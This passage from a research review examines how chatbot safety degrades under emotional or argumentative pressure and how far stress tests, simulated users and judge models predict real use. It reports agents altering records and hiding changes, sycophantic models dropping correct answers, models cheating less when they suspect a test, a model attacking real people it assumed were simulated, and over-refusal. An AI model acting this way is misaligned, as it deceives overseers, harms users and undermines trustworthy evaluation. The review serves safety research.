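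However, a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes new simulated workplaces in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program and mislabelled a transcript. A good score on the original tests is therefore not enough to rule out similar behaviour elsewhere. The models and tasks may differ, so these results don't show that the training failed.

All of these tests involve agents at work, so they provide little evidence about distressed users. Rules and reasoning help only if the model recognises which rule applies. Qwen3.5-397B failed to do this when it mistook delusional conversations for role-play.

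### How training for warmth can backfire

Developers also train models to be friendly, which can weaken other behaviours. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

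The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more mistakes on every task, and the gap changed with what the user added to the question:

| User's message | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
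| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

(The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above most of these averages.)

The first row is a worse baseline because the question contains no pressure. Sadness caused about 4.5 points of extra degradation, the difference between the first and third rows. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. This fits the earlier finding that emotional remarks barely affected GPT-4o mini's accuracy, because a model's response to emotion may depend heavily on how its developer trained it.

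A test of general ability would have missed most of the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

To check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the result. Shorter replies don't explain it either, since the gap was still 7.0 points after they adjusted for length. Telling a model in the system prompt to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

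It is less clear which part of warmth reduces accuracy. The researchers' definition of warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality. A model that learns to validate users more often might easily validate their mistakes too, even if a friendly tone alone would do no harm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but nobody yet knows whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

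Anthropic has described a similar trade-off in its own models. It had them continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, and counted how often they corrected course. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. It used a broad set of conversations, not only bad ones, so some may have needed no correction.

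In a different test, which used long simulated conversations, the same three models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. Avoiding sycophancy from the start and recovering from it are evidently different skills, and training can improve one much more than the other.

### What developers report about sensitive conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 aimed directly to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. With help from clinicians, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used the same guides to train the model and to measure its performance. The table shows the share of replies that followed the guides in more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. In the last column, clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead.

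| Subject | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

On the automated test, replies that broke the guides fell by 89%, 61% and 94% respectively, while the clinicians saw reductions of about half or less. The two comparisons use different older models, so their results don't have to match. But a model trained on a set of guides can be expected to do well when a grader applies the same guides, and clinicians may care about things the guides leave out. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

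These are large improvements on difficult conversations, but they don't measure degradation, because OpenAI gives no scores for the same requests without the distress.

In May 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to address danger that builds up gradually. It trained ChatGPT to use earlier parts of a conversation when interpreting a new message. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about serious warning signs that a model can use in later conversations. OpenAI says safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

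The announcement doesn't give the scores before or after the update. If the 50% is relative, the earlier score can't have been above 67%, since a 50% increase would otherwise take it past 100%. The model would therefore have failed at least a third of these deliberately difficult cases before the update. An increase from 20% to 30% would fit the announcement as well as one from 60% to 90%, but the second model would be much safer.

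Anthropic trained on a more specific kind of pressure. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. Conversations about relationships had the most pushback, and Claude was sycophantic in 25% of them.

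Anthropic created artificial conversations about relationships in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. In tests that continued real conversations where older versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

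This suggests that the gain extended to subjects outside the new training data, although the pressure was much the same. However, many things changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training. It also doesn't report whether the gap between conversations with and without pushback shrank.

Later models have not improved steadily. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which were largely fixed by changing the Claude app's system prompt. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent models, and performed about the same as Mythos 5 over several turns. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, but gave overly long and detailed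 replies in some conversations about reducing the harm of risky behaviour.

Using the system prompt to fix a regression helps people who use Claude's own app, but not those who use another company's service that runs on the same model with a different prompt. A fix in training would reach more people.

### Has any method removed the degradation?

To show that a training method removes degradation, researchers would have to test the model under a kind of pressure that the training didn't include and find that it scores the same as it does without pressure. Training also could not have lowered the score without pressure. None of the results above meets all of these conditions.

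Consistency training nearly stopped jailbreaks in one set, where only 2.9% of harmful requests got through, but 8.4% got through in the other. Over-refusal also rose, and not all of the jailbreaks were new. The training left most of the sycophancy in place. Activation capping and honesty steering left even more failures, and their effects varied with the language or the situation.

Anthropic's rate of zero for agentic misalignment is the best result on a new kind of task. But a model that fails none of n independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. The larger uncertainty is whether the trials resemble the situations that agents will meet, and the newer simulated workplaces suggest that the original tests left out some important situations.

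Many models still abandon correct answers when users simply disagree. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which every model tested gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. The title's "eventually" could mean one challenge or many, so some models may have resisted much longer than others.

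## How well do stress-test results predict behaviour in real use?

Stress tests are better at finding failures than at estimating how often they happen in real use. Simulated users only partly resemble real ones, some models identify the conversation as a possible test, and many tests leave out the safeguards that apps add. The models that grade the conversations also make mistakes. Even a model that passes a few hundred test conversations without a failure could still fail thousands of times among a million users.

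### How realistic are simulated users?

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test that the mental health company Spring Health built to assess how chatbots respond to suicide risk. A language model plays the user. In early versions, it wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, which real users seldom do. The developers now tell the model to match its character's style and to end the conversation if the chatbot stops being useful. The current version has 100 characters, about ten of whom have no suicide risk and serve as a control group.

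Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version with ten characters and 90 conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five measures, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it asked about it. Four judge models then applied the same rules. The table gives their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

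| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 |
| Each judge model with the clinicians' majority view | 0.77–0.82 |
| The four judge models with each other | 0.78 |
| One judge model with itself over five runs | 0.92–0.98 |

The scores were therefore fairly stable whichever judge model produced them. (All the clinicians worked for Spring Health and trained together on the rules, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.)

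The simulated users did less well. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians gave them an average of 3.4 for how realistically they presented as people with mental health concerns and 2.9 for how realistically they communicated. Each simulated user also had instructions to disclose a low, moderate or high amount, but the clinicians' impression matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing among the three levels. This is a serious problem for researchers comparing open danger with hinted danger, because the simulated users may not be hinting as much as intended.

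The judge models agreed with clinicians about equally well on realistic and unrealistic conversations. That supports the scoring, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would treat a real person as it did in the test. Researchers can get closer to real use by starting from real chats, either by using patterns from them, as Transluce did, or by replaying them, as DelusionEval does. DelusionEval's transcripts come only from people who reported harm, however.

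### Test sets and 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, January 2026) compared four published test sets with an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model can offer crisis resources in its reply, while a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can trigger a banner with the same kind of help. The audit looked for conversations in which both layers had failed:

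1. A judge model checked every conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm.
2. The researchers set aside the flagged conversations that Ash's classifier had also caught.
3. Psychologists read the rest to see whether there was a real risk and whether Ash had offered crisis resources.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
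| Judge model flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Ash's classifier also caught | 300 | 156 |
| Classifier missed, psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Neither layer gave crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three misses involved self-harm without any sign of suicidal intent. In one, the only clue was an ambiguous abbreviation in the user's last message.

Three misses in 20,000 conversations is 0.015%, but most of those conversations involved no risk. If every conversation the classifier caught involved a real risk, then 456 + 80 = 536 conversations did, and Ash missed 3 of them, or about 0.6%. The true rate could be higher, because no psychologist read the 19,200 conversations the judge model didn't flag. The December result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge had to flag a conversation in at least three of four runs, whereas one flag was enough in September.

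Stamatis and colleagues conclude that failure rates were far higher on the test sets than in real use. On one set of self-harm prompts, for example, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time at first and 10% of the time after a follow-up message that offered an excuse. However, the test rates aren't directly comparable with those from the audit of real use, because the test sets counted harmful content from the conversational model alone, while the audit counted missing crisis resources from the whole product.

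Another comparison used 30 questions about suicide, which Ash answered directly only 11% of the time. But some of those questions are harmless, and Ash directly answered just 5% of the lowest-risk ones, compared with 100% for three GPT-5 models. Much of Ash's apparent safety on this test is probably over-refusal.

Even with identical scoring, a test made up of dangerous cases should produce a higher failure rate than ordinary traffic:

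real failure rate = Σ (share of conversations of each kind × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose a model fails in 10% of conversations with a certain kind of user, and one conversation in 1,000 involves such a user. Those failures then occur in one conversation in 10,000. A stress test can estimate the 10% failure rate, but only data on real use can show how often such users appear.

Real conversations also contain things test writers might not think of. One Ash user had a private code of shapes and colours to describe self-harm and how close they were to it. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

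### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It makes a test misleading only if the model then behaves differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same whether or not the model thinks it may be in a test.

Some recent models very often suspect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discussed in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), states that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can also recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80%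 of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it believed it or acted on it. Experiments that change what the model believes are more informative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) similarly reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

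A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thinks the test is a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the model may not have that suspicion in real use.

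None of this measures how often a model doubts that a distressed user is real. Alignment evaluations can involve elaborate and unusual situations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for instance, models worked as research assistants inside a simulated AI lab, where they had chances to sabotage safety research. A message from an upset user is much more ordinary, so it may give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. But a simulated user who doesn't write like a person could reveal the test.

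If a model can tell that it is being tested, the test could understate or overstate how much its safety behaviour degrades under pressure. Suppose that a model's true safety score is 90% when the user is calm and 70% when the user is distressed. If the model treats the distressed prompts as a likely test and behaves more carefully, it might score 85% on them, and the measured drop would be 5 points instead of 20. If it instead treats the user as fictional and plays along, the test would exaggerate the drop.

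The best response so far is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI built a tool that imitates the setting in which people use a model. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of april 2026* (2026), models could barely tell its transcripts from real ones. That check used records of coding work, so researchers would have to repeat it with real and simulated crisis conversations. They could also use peralice's method to check whether replies to a distressed user change when the prompt says the conversation is a test.

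### A model and the product around it

The products people use may add a system prompt, classifiers, memory and crisis banners to a model. VERA-MH tests only the text of the model's replies, not pop-ups or handovers to human staff, and it starts every conversation without memory of earlier ones.

A product can be safer than its model. In the Ash audit, the classifier missed about 15% of the conversations with a confirmed or presumed risk (80 of 536), and the conversational model then missed about 4% of those (3 of 80). Together they missed

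0.15 × 0.04 ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. The second figure has to come from cases that the classifier missed. If the researchers had used the model's average miss rate on all cases, they might have been too optimistic, because both layers could struggle with the same subtle messages.

Other features can make a product less safe. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, warns that memory can carry a delusion from one conversation to the next or deepen a user's dependence, although it can also help a chatbot follow someone's progress. The primer also describes a Google policy for prompts that seem very likely to involve self-harm. Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. A test of the model alone would not show how well this policy protects users or whether it might leave them feeling abandoned.

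Products built on the same model can also have different safeguards. Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with stricter biology and cybersecurity safeguards in Fable. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, it left out the additional safeguards it uses in production. Such a test helps show what the model itself has learned, but it may overstate the failures customers see.

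Testing both the model and the product, as Transluce did, avoids most of this problem. Transluce found little difference between the two apart from the crisis banners, so developers can't assume that the product will make up for a weak model.

### When the judge is wrong

In the VERA-MH study, a majority of clinicians judged that a chatbot's conduct had a high potential for harm in 106 ratings. The four judge models each identified between 82 and 90 of these (77% to 85%). DelusionEval's judge was about 78% accurate by a different measure.

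Judge errors can shrink a real degradation. Suppose that a judge catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If its error rates stay the same under pressure, then

measured degradation = (0.80 − 0.05) × true degradation

so a true fall of 20 points would look like 15. But the error rates may not stay the same. Judge models tended to agree with clinicians better when the suicide risk was imminent and the user disclosed it openly. A judge could therefore make more mistakes in conversations where the danger is only implied, and the formula would no longer hold.

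With rare failures, false alarms become the bigger problem. If only 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the same judge would catch 8 of them and flag about 500 safe ones. The reported failure rate would be about 5% when the true rate is 0.1%. In the Ash audit, psychologists found no relevant risk in 264 of the 344 flagged conversations they were given to read. (These were conversations that Ash's classifier had passed over, so a high share of false alarms was to be expected.)

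People can remove false alarms by reading what the judge flags. They also have to read a random sample of what it doesn't flag to find the failures it misses. If psychologists had read 300 of Ash's unflagged conversations and found no missed risk, Stamatis and colleagues could have put an upper limit on the number of misses in the other 18,900.

### Repeated use of a public test

A public test can lose its value as developers use it. Its questions may enter a model's training data, and developers may fix the failures it reveals without fixing similar ones.

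Scores can also rise through selection alone. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally safe versions of a model, and the test has a standard error of 2 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 3.7 points above the versions' true level by luck. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the model will look safer than it is.

Stamatis and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on two public sets of prompts. All three models gave safe replies 100% of the time on the part of SimpleSafetyTests that covers suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. On the other set, which covers suicide and self-harm, 12%, 44% and 29% of their replies, respectively, were harmful. The difference could be due to leaked questions, or to SimpleSafetyTests being easy, since it contains only plainly unsafe requests, which recent models usually refuse. Whatever the cause, a perfect score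 on SimpleSafetyTests doesn't help anyone choose between these models.

Keeping some questions private, as MASK does, makes it harder to train for a test. VERA-MH generates new conversations for every run, which also helps. However, its characters and scoring rules are public, so a developer could still train a model to score well.

### What zero failures can rule out

The 1% limit given earlier for 300 trials without a failure comes from a short calculation. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it has no failures in 300 independent conversations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

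(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A model that fails in 1% of conversations would still get a perfect score on a 300-conversation test about one time in 20. In a million similar conversations, it would fail about 10,000 times.

| Independent conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
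| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million people a week who express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. If each had one such conversation, a 1% failure rate would mean 12,000 failures a week. That rate is the test result's upper bound at 95% confidence, so the actual number of failures could be far lower or even zero.

Repeating the same prompts gives less assurance than testing different ones. The perfect scores on SimpleSafetyTests came from 2,000 replies per model, 100 to each of 20 prompts. If a model always handled a given prompt the same way, there would be only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 14%. VERA-MH's recommended run has 200 conversations, two for each character, so a perfect result could at best rule out failure rates above about 1.5%.

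More simulated conversations would narrow the bound, but they wouldn't show what happens with users whom the simulation doesn't represent.

### No shared standard yet

The same chatbot can get opposite marks on two tests because the test designers disagree about good behaviour. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot should ask a clear question about safety or suicidal thoughts when there may be a risk. Failing to ask counts as high potential for harm, which accounted for 53% of the clinicians' ratings on that measure. Yet in its April 2026 system prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to ask safety assessment questions when it suspects a crisis. A chatbot that followed this instruction closely could fail VERA-MH while behaving as its developer intended.

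Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer for a March 2026 workshop of more than 50 people, including staff from AI labs, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They report that there are not yet any shared definitions, common benchmarks or trusted places to exchange information. Most of the labs they compared offer crisis resources, but the labs publish much less about how they detect a crisis and measure success.

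Participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for labs to test their own systems against their own rules, and they made an industry-wide benchmark a near-term priority. They also discussed a neutral organisation that could hold sensitive conversation data and give researchers access to it. Researchers could then check how closely simulated users resemble real ones and how often each kind of dangerous conversation occurs, without relying on the company whose chatbot they are studying.
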